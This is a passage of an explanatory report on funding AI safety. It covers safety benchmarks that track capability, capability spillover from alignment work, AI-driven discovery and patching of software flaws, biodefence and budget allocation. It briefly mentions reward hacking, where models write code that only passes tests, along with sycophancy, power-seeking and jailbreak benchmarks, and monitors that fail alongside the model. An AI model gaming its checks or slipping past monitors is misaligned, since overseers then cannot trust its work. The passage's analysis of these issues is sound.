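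### What "Safetywashing" measured

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace such arguments with data. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's results into one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

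A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. They arranged every safety score so that a higher number means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
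|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving helpful answers in conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
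| Not seeking power in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −46.1% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model. On some others, more capable models did worse, so nobody could pass off ordinary progress as a solution to the problems those benchmarks measure.

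The topic of a benchmark was a poor guide to where it would fall. Take calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that says 90% and is right 90% of the time. A common measure called the Brier score, for which lower is better, nevertheless gives them very different marks:

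$$0.6\times 0.4=0.24\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\times 0.1=0.09$$

The second model gets a better score because it answers more questions correctly, though its confidence is no better matched to its accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that counts only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

These results are good evidence that safety benchmarks can mislead. They are weaker evidence that safety research speeds up capability, because they compare finished models and don't test how any safety method changed them. A researcher could make a model more truthful without making it better at anything else, even though more capable models are usually more truthful. For a funder, a high correlation is mainly a reason to doubt that a grant would make much difference, since the problem will probably shrink anyway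 as companies build larger models. Ren and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers concentrate on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow.

A later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. BBQ-accuracy is one of the most popular bias tests, and often the only one companies report for a new model, yet its rankings were closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already warned about one version of BBQ, in which the text contains the correct answer and the model only has to read carefully.

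For AI agents, the choice of metric matters as much as the choice of benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. R-Judge's headline score correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe correlated at only 0.16. A program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models on the headline score. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent can look safe because it refuses or because it is incompetent. The top scorer on AgentHarm among 18 models was the small Llama-3.1-8B, which correctly judged only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records safe.

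Wang and colleagues are independent researchers and describe their analysis as exploratory. They found that small samples of models can be badly misleading. With seven models, there seemed to be a strong trade-off between doing well on R-Judge and doing well on AgentHarm, but it disappeared with 18 models.

### Improving safety relative to capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika, who later co-wrote *Safetywashing*, proposed a test for individual methods in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). Researchers measure how much a method improves a safety goal and how much it improves general ability. The method passes if it makes a model safer than ordinary progress in capability would have made it. More cautious researchers can accept only methods that leave general ability almost unchanged.

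Suppose an image-recognition model is right 75% of the time and flags 60% of the unfamiliar images it shouldn't try to classify. Ordinary models with 80% accuracy flag 70% of them. One new method raises detection to 70% and leaves accuracy at 75%. Another raises detection to 70% by raising accuracy to 80%. Only the first method passes, because the second detects no more than an ordinary model with the same accuracy. These numbers are invented, but Hendrycks and Mazeika present real results for this task and conclude that detection can improve without a substantial gain in accuracy.

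They use human feedback as an example of spillover. If people prefer more intelligent answers, training a model on their preferences can make it more capable in general. They suggest training models on lasting human values instead of preferences about tasks such as summarising and coding, and working on honesty and calibration instead of accuracy.

Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study the most serious dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that the rest of the field will improve capabilities without help. The reply was stronger in 2022, when fewer of those problems had been explored, but it still holds for most grants, because companies spend so much on general capability that hardly any funder needs to pay for it. Hendrycks and Mazeika also doubt the argument that a well-intentioned company should race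 ahead of its rivals, because it assumes the company can reliably keep its lead.

However, the test measures only what a model can do, and much of the dispute about RLHF was about whether it made models easier to sell. Christiano himself wrote that RLHF seemed to act indirectly, by making systems more useful, and didn't appear to add the abilities most relevant to risk. A bank could decide to offer its customers a chatbot because of a method that leaves every capability benchmark unchanged. The test also wouldn't detect whether a safety team helps a company attract talented recruits.

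### Nielsen's objection to alignment work

Nielsen's essay is about this commercial effect. In 2024 Nielsen counted successful alignment research as a protective technology, while noting that some of it had plausibly hastened superintelligence. A year later he argued that much of it is counterproductive. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligent AI would give to whoever controls it, so keeping such a system under control doesn't remove the danger. He also argues that alignment makes AI acceptable to customers and governments, which brings that power closer.

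Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent AI to design a virus. An aligned model would refuse, but armies, open-source developers and criminals may want models without such restrictions, and they can adapt the techniques companies used to build the safe ones. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen concludes that companies supply the kind of safety that sells, which leaves society with too little protection against the spread of dangerous technologies. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similar more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

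The usual reply is that somebody will build powerful and unsafe systems regardless. If careful researchers stop working on alignment, the dangerous systems may arrive only a few weeks later and be much harder to control. Christiano wrote that it would be unrealistic to hope that RLHF would go unused because nobody thought of it. This is a good argument against stopping alignment research. Nielsen seems to understate what alignment could prevent. An AI that ran much of the world's infrastructure could kill people by cutting off food and power, without inventing a new weapon or being asked to by a malicious person.

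But the reply is less useful to a donor deciding where to give. If companies can't sell these systems until the systems behave well, the companies will pay for that alignment work themselves, as they already do for training on human feedback. A donor who disagrees with Nielsen about extinction can therefore still agree with him that commercially useful alignment work shouldn't come first.

He proposes that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful, or builds capacity elsewhere, especially in governance and defence. The question is useful, but it would count against some research that only companies can put into practice, such as making a model less willing to help with weapons. His essay also doesn't estimate how much sooner dangerous systems arrive because of alignment research, so it can't show that the harm exceeds the benefit.

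### ARIA's open tools as training tasks

ARIA, the British funder behind the Safeguarded AI programme, openly accepts some spillover into AI capabilities. It wants frontier companies to use its open-source tools to improve their models' formal reasoning on tasks such as verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol.

Dalrymple called this a "win-win", since the tools become more valuable as models get better at proofs. Proof checkers also provide an unusually trustworthy training signal. A model rewarded for passing software tests can learn to write code that handles only those tests, but fooling a proof checker is much harder. The public also gains directly if the models later help to secure water systems and air traffic control.

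On the other hand, formal reasoning is a general ability, so a company trying to build a more powerful model would want better training signals for it. An AI that is good at proving that a program has no flaws may also be good at finding them. Attackers could use that skill to exploit old infrastructure before its owners replace the software.

The case for release still looks stronger. General-purpose models learned to write difficult proofs without ARIA's tools, so the tools probably add little to the pace of progress, and they can't help protect water supplies if they are kept secret. ARIA could roughly check whether the tools add much by training a small model on the tasks and measuring whether it also gets better at attacking software. If the model improved a lot at attacking software but only a little at verification, ARIA would have a reason to withhold the most useful training tasks.

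### A sum for the net benefit

One commenter on Christiano's essay presented him with a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. A simple way to weigh them is

$$\text{net fall in risk}=rP-ts$$

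$P$ is the probability of catastrophe when dangerous systems arrive, and $r$ is the fraction of that probability that the safety method removes. The method also makes those systems arrive $t$ years sooner, and each year of lost preparation adds $s$ to the risk.

Suppose that $P$ is 10%, that the method reduces it by a hundredth, or 0.1 percentage points, and that losing a year of preparation would add one percentage point to $P$. The method's benefit and harm then cancel out if it brings dangerous systems forward by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The table applies these invented values to the range of delays that Christiano and his critic discussed.

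| Dangerous systems arrive earlier by | Risk removed (percentage points) | Risk added (percentage points) | Net effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.10 | 0.02 | Falls by 0.08 |
| 4 weeks | 0.10 | 0.08 | Falls by 0.02 |
| 8 weeks | 0.10 | 0.15 | Rises by 0.05 |
| 16 weeks | 0.10 | 0.31 | Rises by 0.21 |

With these values, the method is beneficial across Christiano's whole range and harmful across his critic's. So two people can agree about how well a method works but disagree about whether anyone should have developed it, because of a difference of a few weeks that nobody can measure.

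Other disagreements fit into the same sum. If half the risk comes from people who misuse obedient systems, as Nielsen fears, a method that only makes systems obedient works on the remaining 5%. It removes 0.05 points and breaks even at less than three weeks. If Christiano is right that delay now leads to a rush later, a year of extra time is worth less. Should it be worth only a quarter as much, even a 16-week speed-up adds less than 0.08 points, and the method is worth having. (Proposals to slow AI development depend on the value of $s$ too.)

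The commenter's dilemma is also half right. If someone else would have finished RLHF before dangerous systems arrived, those systems would have had it anyway, and the early work removes no risk by itself. Its benefit has to come from what researchers did with the extra time. Christiano says he wanted to get the basic method out of the way and start on the harder problems. He admits that the follow-up work didn't go well until models had become much larger, which suggests the head start was worth less than he had hoped.

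### What funders can do

A funder can start with topics where spillover is likely to be small. Removing weapon-making knowledge from a model is a good candidate, because it makes the model less capable in a way few customers will notice. Work on sycophancy is another, because sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. Work on jailbreak resistance also passes the capability test, but it reassures corporate buyers, so it will probably have some commercial effect.

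To judge that effect, funders can ask who would pay for the method if the grant fell through. If a frontier company would, because it needs the method for its next product, the grant probably has little counterfactual value and a large spillover into capabilities. Funders who asked this would screen out a good deal of commercially useful alignment work without having to settle the argument about extinction.

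Funders can also limit publication. A team might publish evidence that a method works but share the details only with developers and evaluators who agree to conditions. This makes most sense for a method with obvious commercial uses that others are unlikely to discover soon. A serious drawback is that the least careful developers will go without the method. If the team belongs to a company, secrecy also gives that company an advantage over its rivals. For most safety research, open publication still seems the better default.

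Requiring measurement is cheaper and has fewer drawbacks. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to come with its correlation with capability, and they warn that researchers applying for grants have a reason to describe capability work as safety work. A funder could require grantees to apply their method to a fixed set of models and report safety and general ability before and after. A requirement in a grant contract is harder to abandon than a voluntary norm. Voluntary norms of this kind have tended to fade. Early research on image models that cope with blurred or damaged pictures used metrics that controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them.

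Grantees need to test enough models for their results to be reliable. When Wang and colleagues drew random samples of seven models from their 18, a quarter of the samples showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, although the correlation across all 18 was close to zero. A grantee who tests only a handful of models could therefore report, in good faith, a strong relationship that doesn't exist, so the grant should pay for the computing time needed to test more.

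## What does defensive AI protect, and who is left out?

Defensive AI can also help attackers, because a model that finds a flaw in a program for its maintainers can find the same flaw for a thief. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders early access to their strongest models for security work, so that the defenders could repair important software before attackers had comparable tools. The models have found flaws much faster than people can repair them, and hospitals, water companies and volunteer programmers are often the last to benefit. Several of the most dependable protections against disease use almost no AI.

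### From a flaw to a repaired machine

Suppose a hospital's drug pumps take instructions over a network. The pump's program sets aside 100 bytes of memory for each message but never checks the message's length, so an attacker could send a longer one, overwrite other parts of the memory and perhaps change a dose. Protecting the patients takes five steps:

1. **Finding the flaw.** An AI model reads the code and notices the missing check.
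2. **Confirming it.** The model sends a 500-byte message to a spare copy of the program, which crashes.
3. **Writing a patch.** A new line of code rejects any message longer than 100 bytes.
4. **Testing the patch.** The long message no longer causes a crash, and ordinary messages still get through.
5. **Installing it.** Somebody updates every pump in every hospital.

The patients are no safer until the last step is done. OpenAI acknowledges in *Daybreak* (2026), the announcement of its tools for defenders, that reports of flaws don't protect anyone by themselves.

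AI has sped up the first step, finding flaws, the most. The security company Trail of Bits asked an OpenAI model to look for flaws in a heavily reviewed program (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). In less than a day, the model built a system for bombarding the program with unusual inputs, which the company thinks would have taken one of its experts two to three weeks. The expensive work now comes after a flaw is found. Models tend to rate every flaw as critical unless the developers have written down which dangers matter to them, and somebody has to write a patch that those developers will accept. OpenAI's newest tools can confirm a flaw, draft a patch and retest the program, but engineers still review each patch, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026).

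That review is useful. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that Trail of Bits rechecked more than 130 changes that software projects had accepted from its programme and found that 21 had broken something else, though none had weakened a security protection. But if the new line in the pump's program mistakenly rejected messages of exactly 100 bytes, some patients might not get their medicine, so a hospital has a decent reason to apply changes more slowly than a website does.

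### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American military research agency that funded the verified helicopter software, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 to test whether AI could handle the first four steps alone. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, explains that teams had to build fully autonomous systems to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The organisers planted flaws in these programs, gave more credit for faster patches, and scored how well the systems judged reports of possible flaws.

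In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), and took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11, all in Java programs. They patched none of the six they found in C, the language of most operating systems and of many devices like the drug pump.

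DARPA puts the average cost at $152 per task. This is not the average cost of repairing a flaw, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* also counts other work as a completed task, such as demonstrating that a flaw exists or correctly judging a report. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. A single buyer would pay less, because seven teams were looking for the same flaws. Neither the $152 nor the $8,300 includes two years of salaries or the $8.5 million in prizes for the top three teams.

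A later scheme gives a better idea of what it costs a public funder to find real flaws. DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software, and by March 2026 it had paid $830,000 for work that uncovered 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is $10,000 per flaw, although the payments may not have covered all the teams' costs. The finalists' systems are open source and much cheaper to run than the big companies' models, so the contest also produced a public good.

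### Early access to the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a month later most of these partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, and more than 10,000 in total. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

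Outsiders can't check most of these claims. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic had withheld the details while almost none of the flaws had patches. Anthropic usually withholds details because attackers could use an unrepaired flaw. That is a good reason, but withholding them makes the company's success hard to verify.

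There is more evidence about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings that Anthropic and the firms reported to a project's maintainers | 5,087 |
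| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Not every report went through every stage, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside review. Some of those will be false alarms. Even so, only about 12% of the reports have led to a patch. In June the share was 6% (97 of 1,596), according to figures in the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. So maintainers have become more productive, but the number of unpatched reports has grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

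Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is harsher, counting only 217 fixes and 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). His count of fixes may fall short of 629 partly because Anthropic hasn't yet published the details of some of them. Garrity also doubts the table's implication that 94% of the reviewed findings were real. That rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers probably won't bother to fix, so it's a poor measure of how many reports were useful. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the reports Anthropic sent him. He found that 19 weren't security flaws and confirmed six as minor ones.

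Other reviewers have had better results. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a review by two European Union cyber agencies, in which maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws found by several AI models and confirmed 95% of them. Stenberg's program has been scrutinized for years, which probably leaves fewer real flaws to find and so a larger share of false alarms. How accurate a model looks will therefore depend on which software it checks.

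OpenAI's main programme for open-source software, Patch the Planet, pays Trail of Bits and other specialists to give maintainers a patch along with the report. By 25 October it had 1,995 findings in 68 projects, according to Exame. The specialists had written 679 patches, and maintainers had accepted 466, equal to 23% of the findings. That's about twice Anthropic's rate. The comparison is rough because the two programmes count different things, but it fits the explanation that maintainers are short of time and a finished patch saves them some.

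Companies that repair their own code also move much faster. Anthropic says its customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It says they were this fast because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

### When both sides have the same tool

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can scan a program before releasing it, they have the source code, and one good patch can protect everybody who installs it. But an attacker needs only one flaw. If a program has 10,000 flaws and defenders repair 100 at random, the repairs barely hinder an attacker. Repairs do more good when both sides are likely to find the same flaws, because the defender then removes the ones the attacker would have used.

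There is some evidence of such overlap. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. This is good news for defenders who go first, and bad news for anyone slow to install a patch. If an attacker has a chance $q$ each day of finding and using a particular flaw, and the owner takes $D$ days to install the patch, the chance of an attack in that time is

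$$1-(1-q)^D$$

Jennifer Roberts, an official at the American health research agency ARPA-H, said health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 in other sectors (Infosecurity Magazine, *#DEFCON*). The table takes its delays from her figures, using 75 days for the other sectors, and adds a very fast organisation that needs a week. The daily chances in the table are invented.

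| Attacker's daily chance | Patch within 7 days | Within 75 days | Within 491 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 7% | 39% |
| 1% | 7% | 53% | 99% |

If AI makes attackers ten times faster, defenders have to install patches about ten times faster to stay as safe as before. A hospital that keeps patching at its old pace goes from a serious risk of a breach to an almost certain one.

Attackers' tools are improving. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simulated multi-step attacks, and Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations. These simulations differ from a real hospital network, where somebody may notice the intruder. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company expects many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On that timeline, early access gives defenders a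 head start of at most a year, and a patch that takes 491 days to reach a hospital arrives after it ends.

The delay isn't always the hospital's fault. Linux developers fixed one serious flaw in mid-October, but two of the largest Linux distributors were still preparing their own versions of the fix at the end of the month, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). In the meantime, the distributors' customers were exposed to any attacker who studied the published fix.

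However, attackers never use most flaws. The following week's *This Week In Security* notes that about 95,000 flaws entered the public catalogue in 2026, but only about 200 joined the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. According to Open Source Security (2026), Garrity found that the number of exploited flaws didn't grow in the first half of the year, even though the number of reported flaws rose sharply. If the 629 flaws that maintainers patched after Anthropic's reports were only as likely as the average flaw to be on the government's list, about one would be on it.

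That estimate is probably too low, because the list leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, Anthropic gives priority to severe flaws, and AI may soon make it worthwhile to exploit flaws that criminals used to ignore. Even so, the estimate is a good reason not to pay defenders by the number of flaws they find. A funder would do better to pay for repairs to software that is widely used and exposed to the internet, or for verified software, which can rule out many flaws at once.

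### Protection against disease

AI could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, which defenders can't stop by distributing a patch over the internet. The main protections are early detection, screening of DNA orders, clean indoor air and protective equipment. Each can fail, so using them together protects people better.

Early detection means looking for a new disease before hospitals fill up, for example by testing sewage for unfamiliar genetic material. AI can help pick out a weak signal, though most of the work is collecting and testing samples. If infections double every five days, an alarm raised 20 days earlier comes four doublings sooner, when there are a sixteenth as many infections to contain. Like a report of a software flaw, the alarm is useful only if someone acts on it.

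Screening works at an earlier stage, when laboratories order DNA. Many order it from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known pathogens and check who the customer is. A list of known pathogens may miss a sequence that nobody has catalogued, and AI that predicts what a sequence does could help detect it. Screening is also a weakest-link good, since a determined customer can look for a supplier that doesn't check.

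Clean indoor air makes it harder for an airborne disease to spread, whoever or whatever started it. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps all remove or inactivate germs in the air. In a standard model, a person's chance of infection in a shared room is

$$P=1-e^{-k/Q}$$

where $Q$ is the rate at which the room gets clean air and $k$ reflects how infectious the disease is, how many infected people are present and how long everybody stays. If a pupil's chance of catching the disease in a stuffy classroom is 20%, doubling the clean air lowers it to about 11%, and doubling it again lowers it to about 5%. The model assumes that the air mixes evenly, so it understates the danger of sitting right next to an infected person.

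Protective equipment works better for close contact. A reusable respirator could let nurses, drivers and power-plant workers keep working during a severe pandemic while scientists develop a vaccine. But somebody has to buy the respirators in advance and make sure they fit.

Strictly speaking, only tools that use AI are defensive AI. An air filter is a resilience measure, even if someone buys it because they fear an AI-designed virus. The difference matters to anyone who thinks the risk from AI may be small.

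| Protection | Does it use AI? | Value if AI risk proves small |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of software flaws | Yes | High, because criminals and spies already attack software |
| Early detection | It can help | High, because of natural epidemics |
| Screening of DNA orders | It can help | Some, because people could misuse DNA without AI |
| Clean indoor air | No | High, because of flu, smoke and natural pandemics |
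| Protective equipment | No | High in a natural pandemic, low between pandemics |
| Training an AI model to refuse help with weapons | The AI is what it changes | Very low |

Suppose two projects cost the same. One prevents $100 million of harm if AI-enabled attacks become a serious danger and nothing if they don't. The other, a programme of air filters, prevents $40 million of harm in the first case and $12 million in the second. The filters are the better choice for anyone who puts the chance of serious danger below one in six. This made-up example shows why someone who doubts the danger from AI can still support a large part of what people who take it seriously want to fund.

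### Where private money stops

Companies spend heavily on defending themselves, and they have begun to spend on the free software they depend on. IBM and Red Hat have announced a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute patches, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). The US government has also set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes as a system for detecting, ranking and patching flaws, housed in the Treasury. It is too early to tell how much these efforts will repair, and a company will naturally start with the software its own customers use.

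Many other projects depend on a few people, some of them unpaid. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the new code. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, told Infosecurity Magazine that messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Another scan may do a project like that more harm than good, while paying a second maintainer for a year would help with every report. The Atlantic Council also expects efforts to fail if they find flaws but ignore a project's ability to respond.

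Hospitals and local utilities have a different problem, since they mostly run software that other people wrote, often on old or unusual machines. Theori, which came third in DARPA's contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators to look for flaws. Some operators didn't see how the tool would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others wanted help but couldn't get permission. Free software wouldn't overcome any of these obstacles.

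OpenAI has also offered to help such organisations, committing $1 billion to protecting essential services in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. But Exame points out that the offer is six months of subsidised access, not cash. Access does little for a water company whose only technician is already busy, and the company may have to start paying just as it learns to use the tool. The offer also includes training and technical support, which could be more useful. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices by working directly with the American health department, hospitals and their suppliers.

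Poor countries have less direct access to the programmes. In June, OpenAI said it had just set up access for defenders with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, all of them rich. It has since added Ukraine. The organisations that joined Anthropic's project in June are based in more than 15 countries, and many supply software to others, so their fixes could protect people far away. But a clinic in a poor country still needs somebody to install the updates, and its equipment may be so old that the manufacturer no longer issues them.

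Protection against disease can also leave poorer people out. Air filters need electricity and regular replacement, and when respirators run short, rich buyers can outbid poor ones. Richer countries have a selfish reason to help, because an outbreak that spreads unnoticed where there are few laboratories will probably reach them later. A funder who wants to support work that would otherwise not happen could start with sewage testing in those places, since companies have little to gain from it in countries where they have no customers.

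### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

The OpenAI Foundation is one of the largest funders that now pay for both kinds of protection. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, its head of AI resilience, Wojciech Zaremba, recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. The Foundation still considers alignment critical, but Zaremba now says society will also need independent research, public infrastructure and new kinds of expertise.

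Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity. Cities burned before they had hydrants and building codes, and early electric wiring killed workers and bystanders before insulated wires, breakers and testing laboratories existed. The programme starts with biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. In biology it favours protection that works against any pathogen, such as air cleaning. In cybersecurity it plans to concentrate on important organisations that can't afford what large companies can.

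These are sensible priorities, and the second addresses the gap that private funding leaves. The comparison with fire is less reassuring than Zaremba suggests. People learned to prevent fires after many that each left most of the world unharmed, but an engineered pandemic might not allow a second attempt. Some of the protections he lists also worked by restricting people, as building codes restrict what builders can build. Zaremba says the critical difference with AI is its speed, but he doesn't propose slowing it down.

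The Foundation has a conflict of interest because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor (2026), writes that its resources come from OpenAI's recapitalization and introduces Zaremba as a co-founder of the company. OpenAI can go on selling more powerful models if governments respond to the dangers of AI by buying air filters and patching software, but the Foundation's shares could lose much of their value if governments limit those models instead. This doesn't show that Zaremba's reasons are insincere, and plenty of people with no stake in OpenAI share them.

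The conflict of interest also matters much more for some grants than for others. An air filter works equally well whoever paid for it. But an evaluator who tests OpenAI's models with the OpenAI Foundation's money is in much the same position as one paid by the company, so the Foundation could pass that money through a separate body it doesn't control. Other donors could also give evaluators priority over air filters, because the Foundation can't easily provide independence.

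## How should a funder divide money among safety research, defensive AI, other protections and slower development?

A donor who pays for independent evaluators because the OpenAI Foundation already buys air filters is choosing between kinds of protection based partly on what others fund. The economic rule for such choices is to move money between fields until the last dollar in each removes the same amount of risk. If another million dollars for safety research would remove more risk than the last million spent on air filters, the donor should move a million from filters to research, and repeat this until the two amounts of risk removed are equal.

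The rule is easy to apply if returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending buys the same fall in risk. Give each field $i$ a weight $w_i$ in proportion to the risk that one doubling removes, and let $x_i$ be the money spent on it. The last dollar in that field then removes risk in proportion to $w_i/x_i$. With a total budget of $B$, this ratio is the same in every field when

$$x_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\,B$$

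Suppose safety research has a weight of 5, defensive AI 3, and other protections, such as clean air and respirators, 2. A funder with $1 billion would then give them $500 million, $300 million and $200 million respectively. These weights are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Slower development is harder to fit into this budget because companies and their customers would bear most of the cost. A funder can still pay for monitoring tools, trained inspectors and policy research.

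### Other people's money and uncertain weights

The division above assumes that nobody else spends anything. If others do, the funder should apply the weights to everybody's spending together and then subtract what the others already provide. With some invented amounts for the others, the same $1 billion divides quite differently:

| Field | Weight | Others already spend | Best total | This funder gives |
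|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 5 | $900 million | $1,150 million | $250 million |
| Defensive AI | 3 | $300 million | $690 million | $390 million |
| Other protections | 2 | $100 million | $460 million | $360 million |

Safety research still has the largest weight but now gets the smallest grant. If others spent $1.5 billion on it, this funder should give it nothing, and give $540 million to defensive AI and $460 million to other protections. But the funder should subtract only spending on work that serves the same purpose. Company spending on making chatbots pleasant to use is a poor substitute for a study of deception, even if both are counted as safety research.

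Uncertainty about the weights can also change the answer. Suppose safety research deserves a weight of 9 if advanced AI turns out to be very dangerous and 1 if it doesn't, while the other two weights stay at 3 and 2. A funder who thinks these cases are equally likely should use the average weight of 5, which gives safety research the original $500 million. If the chance of the dangerous case is only 25%, the average is 3, and safety research gets $375 million. Averaging the best budgets for the two cases would be a mistake, because it ignores how much more is at stake in the dangerous case. At equal odds, it would give safety research about $405 million instead of $500 million.

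Moderate errors in the weights do little harm. If the true weights are 5, 3 and 2 and nobody else is spending, dividing the $1 billion equally is as good as dividing $933 million perfectly. Even using the weights backwards, as 2, 3 and 5, is as good as dividing $760 million perfectly. So a funder probably gains more from finding good projects within each field than from refining the weights. These results depend on the logarithmic curve, which can't be right for a field with almost no money, because it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable.

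### Layers and separate risks

The weights also depend on one another when two protections stand in the way of the same harm. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster only if the model fails, which has a 20% chance, and the defences around it then fail too, which has a 50% chance. The risk is 20% × 50% = 10%. Halving either chance, or both, gives these risks of disaster:

| | Defences fail 50% of the time | Defences fail 25% of the time |
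|---|---|---|
| Model fails 20% of the time | 10% | 5% |
| Model fails 10% of the time | 5% | 2.5% |

Research that halves the chance of model failure cuts the risk by 5 percentage points with the weaker defences, but by only 2.5 with the improved ones. A funder who adds up separate estimates for the two projects would expect them to remove the whole 10-point risk, but together they remove 7.5 points.

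Halving either the chance that the model fails or the chance that the defences fail halves the risk, so the funder should start with whichever is cheaper to halve. The 50% must be the chance that the defences fail *when the model has failed*. If a monitor misses the same problems as the model and fails in 90% of those cases, the risk is 18%, even if the monitor works well under ordinary conditions.

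Dividing money is simpler when projects address separate risks. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster caused by AI and an independent 10% chance of a natural pandemic. The chance of at least one is 19%. Halving the AI risk lowers this by 4.5 percentage points, or by 4.75 if somebody has already halved the pandemic risk. The benefits roughly add, so the funder can judge each project mostly on its own.

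Many protections belong to both groups. A respirator is a second layer of protection against a virus someone designed with an AI model's help, and the main protection for a nurse in a natural pandemic. Better safeguards in AI models make the respirator less valuable against the designed virus but not against the natural one.

### Pandemics and asteroids

Asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness both protect against rare disasters, but it is much easier to see what the money buys.

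| | Spending | What people can measure | Evidence that it works |
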